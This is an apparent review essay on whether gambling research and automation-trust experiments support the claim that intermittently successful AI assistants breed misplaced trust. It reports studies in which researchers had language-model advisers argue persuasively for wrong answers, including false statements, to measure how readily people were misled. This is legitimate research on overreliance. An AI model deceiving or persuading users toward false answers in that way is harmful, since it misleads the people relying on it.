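A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing at no cost to the casino.

*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which examined near misses. Most of those that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal that rises as people sweat, found that near misses increased it. Nine found that near misses affected people's motivation to play or persist. Players still often found near misses unpleasant.

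The evidence on how near misses affect players' behavior was mixed, so wanting to keep playing is a poor guide to whether people do. Three studies found that near misses made sessions longer, and three found no effect on how many times people gambled. After a near miss, bets rose in one study, fell in another and did not change in a third.

Pisklak and colleagues found serious problems in two of the three studies that reported longer sessions. In the first, by Kassinove and Schare, near misses made up 15%, 30% or 45% of outcomes for different groups. After the wins stopped, the groups played 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more times on average. Individual results varied so widely that these averages may be unreliable. The test phase also had no near misses, so it is hard to see how near misses could have kept people playing. Ghezzi and colleagues later ran three similar experiments. Only one found that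 near-miss frequency had an effect, and in that experiment the most effective frequency was 66%.

The second study, by Côté and colleagues, had a different flaw. It gave players 12 near misses and 9 wins before the test, and a near miss came immediately before every win. Players therefore had a good reason to continue after a near miss, because 75% of near misses were followed by a win. On a real slot machine, a near miss does not help predict the result of the next spin.

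Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the pigeon experiments, they replaced wins with either near misses or less win-like "far misses" and counted each bird's responses under both conditions. In one version, the birds averaged 613 responses with near misses and 784 with far misses. In another, they averaged 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also had 296 students play a similar game for money. The wins stopped at the 300th trial, and 178 students played on past it. The kind of miss again made no significant difference.

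These results do not prove that near misses have no effect. The students' data are only weak evidence, about 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. In a final experiment, pigeons learned that a coloured light predicted food, but the light did not make them persist once the food stopped. Pisklak and colleagues took this as a sign that counting responses after rewards stop may be a poor way to detect such effects. That possibility casts doubt on both the earlier positive studies and their own negative ones.

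Researchers still disagree about whether near misses prolong play. *Associations Between Taq1A/C957T Polymorphic Variants and Autonomic Responsivity* states that they help to do so. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, mention later work suggesting that Pisklak and colleagues may have missed the effect because their symbols did not spin like real reels. King-Parker and Sharman also describe a study by Sundali and colleagues in which near misses changed where real roulette players placed their next bet but did not make them play longer.

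Near misses are a weak basis for claims about assistants because an almost-correct answer can be useful. Pisklak and colleagues contrast the slot machine with a basketball player practising free throws, who can learn from a ball that nearly goes in. A programmer whose patch passes every test but one is more like the basketball player, because the failed test shows what to fix and the next attempt can start from the existing code. If the programmer discards the patch and sends the same prompt again, the near miss may be of very little use in predicting the next result.

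### Losses disguised as wins

The gambling research most relevant to calibration concerns losses disguised as wins, which are payouts that are smaller than the bet but that the machine presents as wins. They occur on machines that let people bet on several lines of symbols at once. In an example from *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010), a player bets $3.75 and gets $1.25 back. The player has lost $2.50, but the machine highlights the matching symbols and chimes as it counts up the payout.

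Dixon and colleagues obtained the design documents for the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania and calculated all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. With a bet on one line, 5.1% of spins are wins and none are disguised losses. With bets on all 15 lines, 14.2% are wins, 18.4% are disguised losses and 67.4% are ordinary losses, so more than half of the outcomes that the machine presents as wins lose the player money.

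Betting on more lines makes celebrations more frequent without improving the rate of return. King-Parker and Sharman describe a simulation of 5,000 spins of another game. Betting one credit on a single line paid out on 15.4% of spins, and betting one credit on each of 20 lines paid out on 47.9%. Both versions returned 90.5% of the money bet. The 20-line player bet 20 times as much and so lost 9,496 credits, while the single-line player lost 475. In an experiment that Graydon describes, 94% of experienced gamblers preferred a 20-line game to a single-line game with a similar rate of return.

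Dixon and colleagues had students with no recent slot-machine experience play Lobstermania on all 15 lines. Among the 40 whose skin conductance they could analyse, wins and disguised losses produced similar responses, both larger than those to ordinary losses. Heart rate, however, slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss. *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines* (Dixon, Collins and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment with the opposite pattern, in which disguised losses resembled ordinary losses in skin conductance and wins in heart rate. These mixed results make it hard to conclude that the body treats a disguised loss as a win.

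The evidence about what players believe is more consistent. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games* (Jensen, Dixon and colleagues, 2013), 47 novices played 200 spins and then estimated how often they had won. Those who had seen more disguised losses gave higher estimates. When they later described outcomes aloud as they played, most called disguised losses wins. Jensen (2011), in *Winning While Losing on Multiline Slot Machine Games*, had already found inflated estimates when the games compared had the same number of real wins and rate of return.

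Other researchers changed the sounds. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, had 96 gamblers play 200 spins with winning sounds and 200 without. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, compared a game with the usual winning sounds to one that played a negative sound after disguised losses. The negative sound also followed ordinary losses in their first experiment, with 73 students, but followed only disguised losses in their second, with 70 students. Players in both studies estimated how many times they had won more than they bet.

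| Experiment | Real wins in 200 spins | Estimate with winning sounds | Estimate with changed sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, silence | 28 | 36 | 33 |
| Scarfe and colleagues, first experiment, winning sounds first | 27 | 50 | 38 |
| Same experiment, negative sounds first | 27 | 44 | 46 |
| Second experiment, winning sounds first | 27 | 49 | 38 |
| Same experiment, negative sounds first | 27 | 53 | 50 |

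Players overestimated their wins in every row, but by quite different amounts. The gamblers in the 2013 experiment saw 28 disguised losses and overestimated their wins by only 8, so they cannot have remembered most of the disguised losses as wins. Students in the first row for Scarfe and colleagues saw 39 disguised losses and overestimated their wins by 23.

It is also unclear how well a different sound corrects the error. Scarfe and colleagues found that negative sounds lowered estimates only for people who had already played with the winning sounds, perhaps because those people noticed the contrast. But in Dixon and colleagues' 2015 experiment, 157 people were each given only one kind of sound, and those who heard negative sounds after losses still made accurate estimates. Scarfe and colleagues report that silence did much less in that experiment, and suggest that the winning animations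 may still have misled people.

Explaining disguised losses to players also helps. Graydon, Dixon and colleagues (2017), in *Losses disguised as wins in multiline slots*, showed some of 54 novices a short animation about these losses. The animation significantly reduced how much they overestimated their number of wins in a game with many disguised losses.

These experiments show that people can overestimate how often they succeeded after a run of mixed results. The previous section showed how an AI user might do the same by counting missed errors as successes, and Thomas's essay makes a similar argument about code that only looks like progress. The cause is misleading feedback rather than unpredictability. A machine that produced a disguised loss on every third spin would be predictable, but there is no obvious reason why its players would count their wins more accurately.

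### How assistants differ from slot machines

A slot player pays for every spin and loses money on average. Many people pay a monthly fee for an assistant, so another attempt takes only time and may well be worth making. The laboratory games resemble assistants more than casinos in this respect, because players gained money on an average bet. The gain was about 4 or 13 pence in the experiment by James and colleagues, depending on the machine, and 3 cents in the one by Pisklak and colleagues. Continuing to play was therefore easier to justify than it would be in a casino. The random rewards were also not irresistible, since 118 of the 296 students in the experiment by Pisklak and colleagues left before the wins stopped.

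The possible losses also differ. A slot-machine player can lose no more than the bet on each spin, and the loss is over within seconds. A user given a wrong answer by an assistant can lose far more than the time spent getting it, and the loss may come weeks later. Gambling experiments cannot show how people respond to that kind of loss.

Slot machines are also much faster than AI assistants. Dixon and colleagues put the usual pace at one spin every 3 to 6 seconds. In Scientific American's *How ‘Dark Patterns’ in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling*, the psychologist Jamie Torrance blames this speed for dark flow, a trancelike absorption. Some chat answers arrive nearly as quickly, but a coding agent may work for minutes or hours, which leaves the user time to do something else.

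The evidence on speed and absorption is thinner than the popular account suggests. James and colleagues found that people persisted more when the gap was longer, although their longest gap was only 10 seconds. Two of the sound experiments measured flow with a questionnaire. Scarfe and colleagues found that flow fell when people played the game with negative sounds after the one with winning sounds, but not when they played them in the other order. Dixon and colleagues found in 2013 that turning the sounds off made no difference to flow. Neither experiment varied how predictable the wins were.

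Mood may matter more than the schedule for some players. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* considers absorption together with depression. In the experiment by James and colleagues, people who were more depressed kept betting longer after the wins stopped, but only in the group with frequent wins and short gaps. James and colleagues note that depressed people often prefer fast, random games that relieve a bad mood. Someone might turn to an assistant for similar relief, but they would then be looking for absorption, which a reliable tool could also provide.

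Slot machines require no skill, but better instructions can improve an assistant's results, and users can learn which tasks to avoid. Trying again with a new prompt is therefore often reasonable, unlike pressing the spin button again. Because wording can affect the result, it is also harder for users to notice when it didn't. If a reworded prompt works, the user may credit the wording when another run of the original would have worked too. Participants in the drug task made this kind of mistake even though their choices had no effect.

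The most important difference between slot machines and AI assistants is that slot machine players can see the result. The machine displays the bet and the payout after every spin, so players can work out whether they lost money, yet they still misjudge how often they win. An assistant usually displays nothing that separates a right answer from a wrong one, and a wrong answer can be just as fluent, so its success rate should be even easier to misjudge.

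A user's false impression of success is harder to correct with an assistant than with a slot machine. A casino could play a negative sound after every loss disguised as a win because the machine calculates every payout. An assistant could give an equally reliable warning only if something had already identified the error. Tests can sometimes do this in areas such as programming, but to find errors in a summary of a long meeting, a person might have to read the whole transcript.

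### What carries over to the three links

Gambling research gives some support to the first link, that unpredictable success makes people return. People who have won less often keep playing for longer after the wins stop. But they played less while the wins continued, and James and colleagues did not vary unpredictability separately from the win rate. A test of unpredictability alone would compare, for example, a machine that pays out at random on half its spins with one that pays out on every second spin.

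The second link, that returning raises trust, has less support. The closest evidence comes from the 2013 sound experiment. Among gamblers without a gambling problem, those who played slot machines at least monthly did not differ significantly from less frequent players in their estimates of how often they won. These groups had only 20 and 26 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Moderate-risk and problem gamblers gave higher estimates, but the experiment cannot show whether gambling inflated their beliefs about winning or those beliefs led them to gamble. The third link, that trust makes people accept errors, has no counterpart on a slot machine.

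Disguised losses suggest that the influence might run the other way, with people returning because they overestimate their success. Scarfe and colleagues describe an experiment in which gamblers played 100 spins with few, some or many disguised losses and could then continue as long as they liked. High-risk gamblers continued longest after a moderate number. If inflated estimates alone kept people playing, those who saw the most disguised losses should have continued longest. The experimenters suggest that very frequent celebrations may reveal the trick.

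## Experiments on trust in automation

Aviation psychologists have long studied how people come to accept a machine's errors. They ask people to supervise equipment that sometimes fails, and they count the failures those people miss.

Researchers became interested in trust in automation because of accidents. In 1987, an airliner crashed just after takeoff from Detroit, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the wing flaps and slats or used the checklist that would have revealed this, and the take-off warning system had also failed. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, attributes the crash partly to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants and so missing failures.

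### Steady and shifting reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency, in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the main part of the same study, in which 24 people did three tasks at once: keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks, and supervising an automated system that monitored four gauges.

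When a gauge went wrong, the system usually detected the fault and reset the gauge within four seconds. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key before the gauge reset itself. Participants knew that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant condition, the system caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for half the people and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, the system alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

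People in the variable condition detected 82% of the system's failures, compared with 33% in the constant condition. The gap was not significant in the first ten minutes but was significant in every later block. The table shows the results these rates would give over the ten blocks before the researchers switched the system off, assuming that both halves of the constant condition detected a third of failures.

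| Reliability of the system | Faults it missed | Faults the person missed too |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% throughout | 20 | 13 |
| 56.25% throughout | 70 | 47 |
| Alternating, 71.9% on average | 45 | 8 |

Based on these figures, the variable group, whose system alternated in reliability, let fewer faults through than the constant group, whose system was consistently better. For the last 20 minutes, the system caught no faults. The constant group improved during this period but still did not do as well as the variable group.

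The other 16 people apparently had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly every failure, whether the automation's reliability was steady or shifting. In this experiment, then, people became complacent only when other work competed for their attention.

### What "variable" meant

Failures came at unpredictable moments in both conditions, so this result doesn't show that unpredictable tools keep people alert, which would contradict the slot-machine claim. The variable condition also changed the rate of failure, on a regular schedule. Complacency appeared in the constant condition, which is the one that matches intermittent success.

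Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form an early impression of a device and don't reconsider it as long as the device behaves the same way. A change in the failure rate gives them a reason to reconsider it.

There is some evidence against a simpler explanation, that people in the variable condition stayed alert because they regularly met bad spells with seven failures in ten minutes. People with the steady 56.25% system met seven failures in every ten minutes, but they did not do significantly better than people with the steady 87.5% system. If the groups were equal in size, though, only six people used each steady system, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

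The design may also have sustained complacency, because a missed fault disappeared after ten seconds and left no trace. In a typical block, a participant who noticed a third of the 56.25% system's failures would see it fix nine faults and fail on two or three, and could reasonably conclude that it was about 80% reliable. In the formal models, too, a user's estimate of reliability rises because errors go unseen.

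An AI assistant that does one kind of job resembles the constant condition more closely. It fails at a fairly steady rate and at moments the user cannot foresee, and an error the user misses often has no visible effect for weeks. Someone who sends a mixture of requests all day will also meet a similar number of failures each hour, even though the assistant's uneven abilities make the failure rate vary from one request to the next. A model update or a new kind of work is more like the variable condition, because it changes the rate for a long spell. Even then, the user has to see some of the failures to notice the change.

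The experiment cannot settle the slot-machine claim because no participant used a system with predictable failures, such as one that always missed faults on the third gauge. It shows that people miss many of the failures of a steadily imperfect machine, but not whether they would have caught more if the failures had followed a pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) hints that they would, citing research suggesting that complacency with highly reliable systems is worse when people get no explanation of how the system behaves.

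### Whether complacency is a mistake

People with three tasks and limited attention have to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect a machine that usually works. Merritt and colleagues note that the definition of complacency is circular for this reason. If researchers infer complacency whenever someone misses a failure, they cannot then use complacency to explain the miss. Some researchers want to compare how often people check with how often they should, and Lijo's model of checking time provides that kind of baseline.

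The flight-simulator experiment has no such baseline. Participants were told to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, and the researchers describe no penalty for missing a fault. But the people who caught 82% of failures did no worse at tracking or fuel management than the people who caught 33%. They seem to have had enough attention for all three tasks, and the constant group probably did too. That makes it harder to defend the constant group's neglect as a good use of limited attention, although a small experiment could have missed a modest decline in performance on the other two tasks.

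### Replications and rarer failures

Later experiments found the effect of steady reliability again, but they were small and some made less even comparisons. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre of the screen in case people had been missing failures at the edge of their vision, but this did not help. Only twelve people took part, six using a system that was steadily 87.5% reliable and six using the alternating one. The alternating system failed more than twice as often, so its users also had more practice at catching failures. Bagheri and Jamieson replicated the basic finding in 2004.

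Prinzel used the same two reliability schedules with 30 people, most of whom held or were working towards a pilot's licence. They were first divided into halves by how confident they were in their ability to monitor a display, though both halves had performed equally well on earlier monitoring tests. Steady reliability led to complacency only in the less confident half. But when the workload rose and participants could hand the tracking task to the automation, 87% of the less confident half did so, compared with none of the confident half, and the less confident half then monitored the gauges better. People who doubt their own ability may rely too much on automation that is steadily reliable, but use it more sensibly when their workload rises.

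Most of these systems failed several times an hour. Modern equipment fails much less often, and rare failures are harder to study because each participant provides little data. Prinzel describes an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in which an air-traffic aid failed twice in two hours. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second. They showed little sign of complacency, possibly because they had only one task. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail just once in a session. When participants had other tasks to do, many missed the failure, especially if it came late.

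*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs in both experts and novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Eye-tracking studies described by Merritt and colleagues support the review's emphasis on attention. In these studies, people who missed failures had looked less often at the part of the screen showing what the automation was doing.

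Some kinds of failure are also harder to notice than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several displays at once, with automation reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants failed to detect the system's misses (real events it did not report) about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures of either kind when they were busy. An AI summary that leaves out an important objection from a meeting is like a miss, because nothing on the page draws attention to the omission.

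### Following bad advice

The gauge experiments tested whether people notice that a machine has done nothing. Assistants more often do something wrong, and a person then has to decide whether to go along with it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the aid didn't prompt them, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong prompt. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, neither training nor instructions prevent it, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

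People would do better without an aid if they follow it often enough when it is wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that aids may stop helping when their reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. The best agent in the simulated office of Barres and colleagues, at 68.2%, would fall just below that range.

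The threshold is only a rough guide, because whether an aid helps depends on how well the person does without it. Someone who gets 90% of cases right alone does worse by deferring to an aid that is right 80% of the time, while someone who gets 60% right does much better. The estimate also comes from aids that help people detect or diagnose something they would have examined anyway. An agent that writes a program saves much more work when it succeeds, so it can be worth using at a lower success rate if checking the program takes little effort.

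An experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates that an aid may add little on an easy task. Students sorted shapes into ellipses and circles, sometimes with suggestions from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. They took longer to answer correctly with the 50% aid than with no aid, and even the 82% aid did not make them significantly faster.

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random instead of giving each aid its own session, as they had before. The aids' reliability then had less effect on people's performance. This is worrying for general-purpose assistants, which handle many kinds of task through one text box and are more reliable at some than others. Users can adjust to a tool's reliability only if they can tell which kind of task it is helping with and remember how well it did on that kind before.

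### When trust and reliance come apart

The second and third links of the slot-machine claim require people's trust to rise with use and to affect what they do. Researchers at Dalhousie University have tested both in three similar experiments. In each, people viewed 300 images made up of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and said which colour was more common. An automated aid also gave an answer. Over six blocks, its reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%.

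In the first experiment, by Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was steadily improving. People's accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, so they were presumably using its advice.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, directly measured how people used an automated aid. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The researchers counted how often participants who had disagreed with the aid switched to its answer. They called this dependence, which is a form of reliance. Participants also rated their trust every ten images, but they never found out which answers were right.

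Trust ratings did not change detectably in either group. Over the whole experiment, dependence rose by an estimated 10 percentage points or so with the improving aid and fell by about 15 with the deteriorating one, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points. The difference between the two trends was significant, but neither trend was significant alone. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 139 recruits because their own first answers were barely better than guesses, although those people would have had the most to gain from a good aid.

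People depended more on the more reliable aid even without outcome feedback, but they may not have noticed its reliability at all. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. That person is wrong in 30% of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in all of their disagreements with an aid that is always right. People tend to feel less sure of their wrong answers, so they would switch to the better aid's answer more often even if they had learned nothing about the aid. Dependence that follows reliability is therefore weak evidence that people are well calibrated.

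In a follow-up, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the right answer after every image. Trust again stayed flat, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability this time. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than chance. By the end, both groups had seen the aid get 75% of answers right, so anyone who weighed all their experience equally should have ended with the same opinion of it.

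The difference between the groups may be less certain than it looks, because the reported statistics imply more than 450 independent observations from only 80 people. The analysis probably treated repeated ratings by one person as if they came from different people. Holland and Neyedli also inferred reliance from people's accuracy instead of measuring it. Still, if first impressions do last this long, a user who happens to start with tasks an assistant does well may keep trusting it when the tasks change.

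Other experiments found that people do learn from feedback. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, they saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. In one experiment, the aid was right 75% of the time throughout for some students and alternated between 95% and 55% for others. Across the experiments, students' estimates moved slowly and only partway towards the aid's true reliability, and recent results had a large influence on them.

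The delta rule, one of the models Strickland and colleagues consider, can produce this pattern. After each result, the person moves their estimate of the aid's reliability a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the aid was right and towards 0% if it was wrong. With a fraction of 0.05, a single failure lowers an estimate of 75% to about 71%. If the aid's reliability suddenly drops from 95% to 55%, the estimate will still be about 60%, on average, after 40 more results. Even when the aid's reliability is constant, the estimate keeps moving by several points as successes and failures happen to cluster, so the aid seems to have good and bad spells.

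Even an ideal observer needs many results to detect a small drop in an aid's success rate. Suppose the observer knows the old rate and the rate it may have dropped to, and at first considers each equally likely to be the current one. If the rate has in fact dropped from 95% to 55%, the observer needs five or six results on average to be 95% sure of it. If it has dropped from 90% to 80%, the observer needs about 70. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people did not notice changes in a robot's reliability in the way probability would predict.

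Estimates changed in Hutchinson's experiments while trust stayed flat in Holland and Neyedli's, which may be partly because the questions were worded differently. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next classification would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli asked people how far they agreed that they could trust the system. A person can notice that an aid has got worse without revising a general attitude towards it. If so, a flat trust rating does not prove that people have failed to learn, and studies of AI assistants that use only such ratings will be hard to interpret.

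None of this evidence supports the idea that returning to a tool raises trust in it. When experimenters fixed the number of uses, trust fell in one experiment and stayed flat in two, and in Hutchinson's experiments participants' estimates of reliability followed the aid's actual record. However, these participants had a way to notice errors, because they either learned the right answer or could judge the image themselves. People who ask an assistant about something they know nothing about often can't do either.

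Evidence is mixed on whether people who trust automation more accept more of its errors. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively. But Zhang and colleagues describe another in which changes in people's trust and in their estimates of an aid's reliability did not significantly predict how well they caught its failures. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites further work in which an aid's accuracy changed without a matching change in either trust or dependence.

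### Giving up on a tool that errs

People also often leave helpful automation unused. Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse, and they call overreliance misuse. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named one form of disuse algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants could tie their pay to forecasts made by a statistical model or by a human. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

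People often underestimate imperfect aids, too. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Each participant was told beforehand that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability. Those told 90% judged it more accurately, so in this experiment an exaggerated description produced better calibration than a true one.

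Merritt and colleagues distinguish high expectations of how well automation performs from the all-or-none belief that a machine either works or is broken. A common explanation, that people expect machines to be perfect and overreact when they are not, treats these as one belief. In earlier research that Merritt and colleagues describe, only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after an error. This suggests that telling users to expect less of an assistant may not stop them from abandoning it. They would also have to accept that a tool can fail at one request and still be useful for the next.

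The kind of error also affects trust. According to Zhang and colleagues, failures on easy tasks reduce trust more than failures on hard ones, because people notice them more. This is likely to affect trust in AI assistants, whose jagged abilities mean they sometimes fail at things a child could do. *Type of automation failure* (2004) found that false alarms reduced trust more than misses did, and Foroughi and colleagues found that people were much better at noticing false alarms. These results suggest that people lose trust because of the errors they can see, which are not always the most harmful ones.

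This partly explains when each mistake occurs. Complacency is most likely when people already have the tool running, have other work to do and would have to make an effort to notice a failure. Aversion is most likely when people see the failure clearly and can choose whether to use the tool again, particularly if they think they could do the job themselves. In both cases, people with more self-confidence rely less on the tool. In Prinzel's experiment, complacency affected only the less confident people, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people ignored automated advice when they trusted themselves more than the aid.

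Participants in the complacency experiments had to keep working with the system whatever they thought of it, so those experiments were very unlikely to reveal aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes, which left little chance of observing complacency. Users of AI assistants are in both situations at different times. Someone who catches an assistant inventing a reference may never ask it for references again, yet keep accepting its summaries without checking for omissions.

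## Experiments with language-model assistants

Most aids in the automation experiments gave only a verdict, such as a colour. An assistant built on a language model can also explain its answer, respond to doubts and compliment the user, even when the answer is wrong. Several teams have tested how people react, usually by secretly controlling how often the assistant errs.

### An adviser that is right half the time

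Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an adviser's track record affects people's reliance on it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language-model adviser and answered them again. For each conversation, the researchers assigned the model an answer, told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make false statements.

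In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with one group of participants, twice with a second group, and never with a third. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Those first answers were right about half the time in every group, so the adviser's accuracy on the fifth question was similar across groups. Any difference in how many people it persuaded in the fifth conversation should therefore come from its record in the first four.

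In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The gap between 95% and 80% could be due to chance, although students' confidence shifted significantly further towards the adviser's answer when it had always been right.

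Participants were already unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, 61% is high. With only two options, people have good reason to doubt an adviser that has just been wrong four times in a row, and they could have acted on that doubt just by keeping their first answer.

The half-right adviser resembles an intermittently successful assistant. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow each adviser in real life, giving the half-right one 3.9 out of 7, the always-right one 4.1 and the always-wrong one 2.5. They had noticed the half-right adviser's mistakes, rating how often it said incorrect things at 4.6, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. This seems to support the slot-machine claim, since an adviser that succeeded unpredictably earned nearly as much trust as one that succeeded every time.

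But many people rated the always-right adviser just after it had made a mistake. In the fifth conversation, it argued for a wrong answer with 24 of the 40 participants in the analysis. It persuaded 96% of them, and they then found out that it had misled them. The near-tie also did not recur in Experiment 4, where people who got feedback rated an always-right language model as significantly more reliable than a half-right one.

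People also relied less on the half-right adviser as they gained experience with it. Among participants who disagreed with it, the share it persuaded fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. For the always-right adviser, the share rose from 80% to 95%.

### What outcome feedback changes

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them on the last question, so the advisers' records made no difference. Participants suspected that the always-right adviser had been wrong less often than the other two, but this did not change whose advice they took.

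Experiment 3 dropped the half-right adviser and randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, about half of the students got a one-line hint stating an answer.

| Adviser's record | Feedback | Persuaded by a conversation | Persuaded by a hint |
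|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded slightly more people in conversation than the always-right one, but the difference was not significant. When people received feedback, they relied far more on the always-right one.

Feedback also made people more likely to accept a good adviser's mistake. When the adviser gave a wrong answer after four right ones, it persuaded 67% of people who had received feedback to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Jones and colleagues do not test this difference separately, but it is large for groups of around 50. It is the best experimental evidence so far for the third link in the slot-machine claim, that raised trust makes people accept errors.

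Participants who gave way were not necessarily overreliant, though. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who starts with no opinion about an adviser and sees it answer four out of four questions correctly should put its chance of being right next time at 5 in 6, well above the 55% of participants' high-confidence answers that were right. Deferring to it would usually have led to the right answer, but the experiment tested only a case where it led to a wrong one.

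Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice got feedback throughout. Before the last question, their adviser had been right either every time or half the time. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers may have known too little to explain even a correct answer convincingly.

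This experiment also tests the second link, that returning to an assistant raises trust in it. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. The fairest baseline is 74%, the rate in first conversations where it was equally likely to argue for a right or a wrong answer. Reliance rose from that baseline to 90% after a perfect record, although the increase was only marginally significant in another version of the analysis. After a mixed record, reliance fell to 55%. Repeated use of an intermittently successful adviser therefore lowered reliance when people saw the outcomes. In Experiment 2, where people did not see them, reliance stayed roughly level from one conversation to the next.

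People without feedback still rejected some of what they heard. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which concerned questions they felt sure about, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet people who had resisted its false arguments were no more sceptical of it on the last question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Users who catch an assistant's mistake may also correct it and trust the assistant as much as before.

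The experiments covered only five conversations, which in Experiment 1 lasted little more than a minute on average. Four results are too few to distinguish a good adviser from a perfect one, since an adviser that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all four right. The errors were also unusual because the models were instructed to win the argument, whereas ordinary assistants mostly err by accident and may back down when challenged. Participants earned nothing for being right. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept everyday mistakes, but the difference between having feedback and not having it is convincing because it appeared again under random assignment.

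### Relying on an assistant with no record

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random.

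People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. If the two kinds of puzzle were equally common, that averages about 51%, so the assistant helped slightly overall. But people's confidence in their answers rose from 65% to 77%, more than twice as much as their accuracy.

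In the third study, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. People did better, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Feedback seems to reduce overreliance without ending it, although this study combined feedback with payment.

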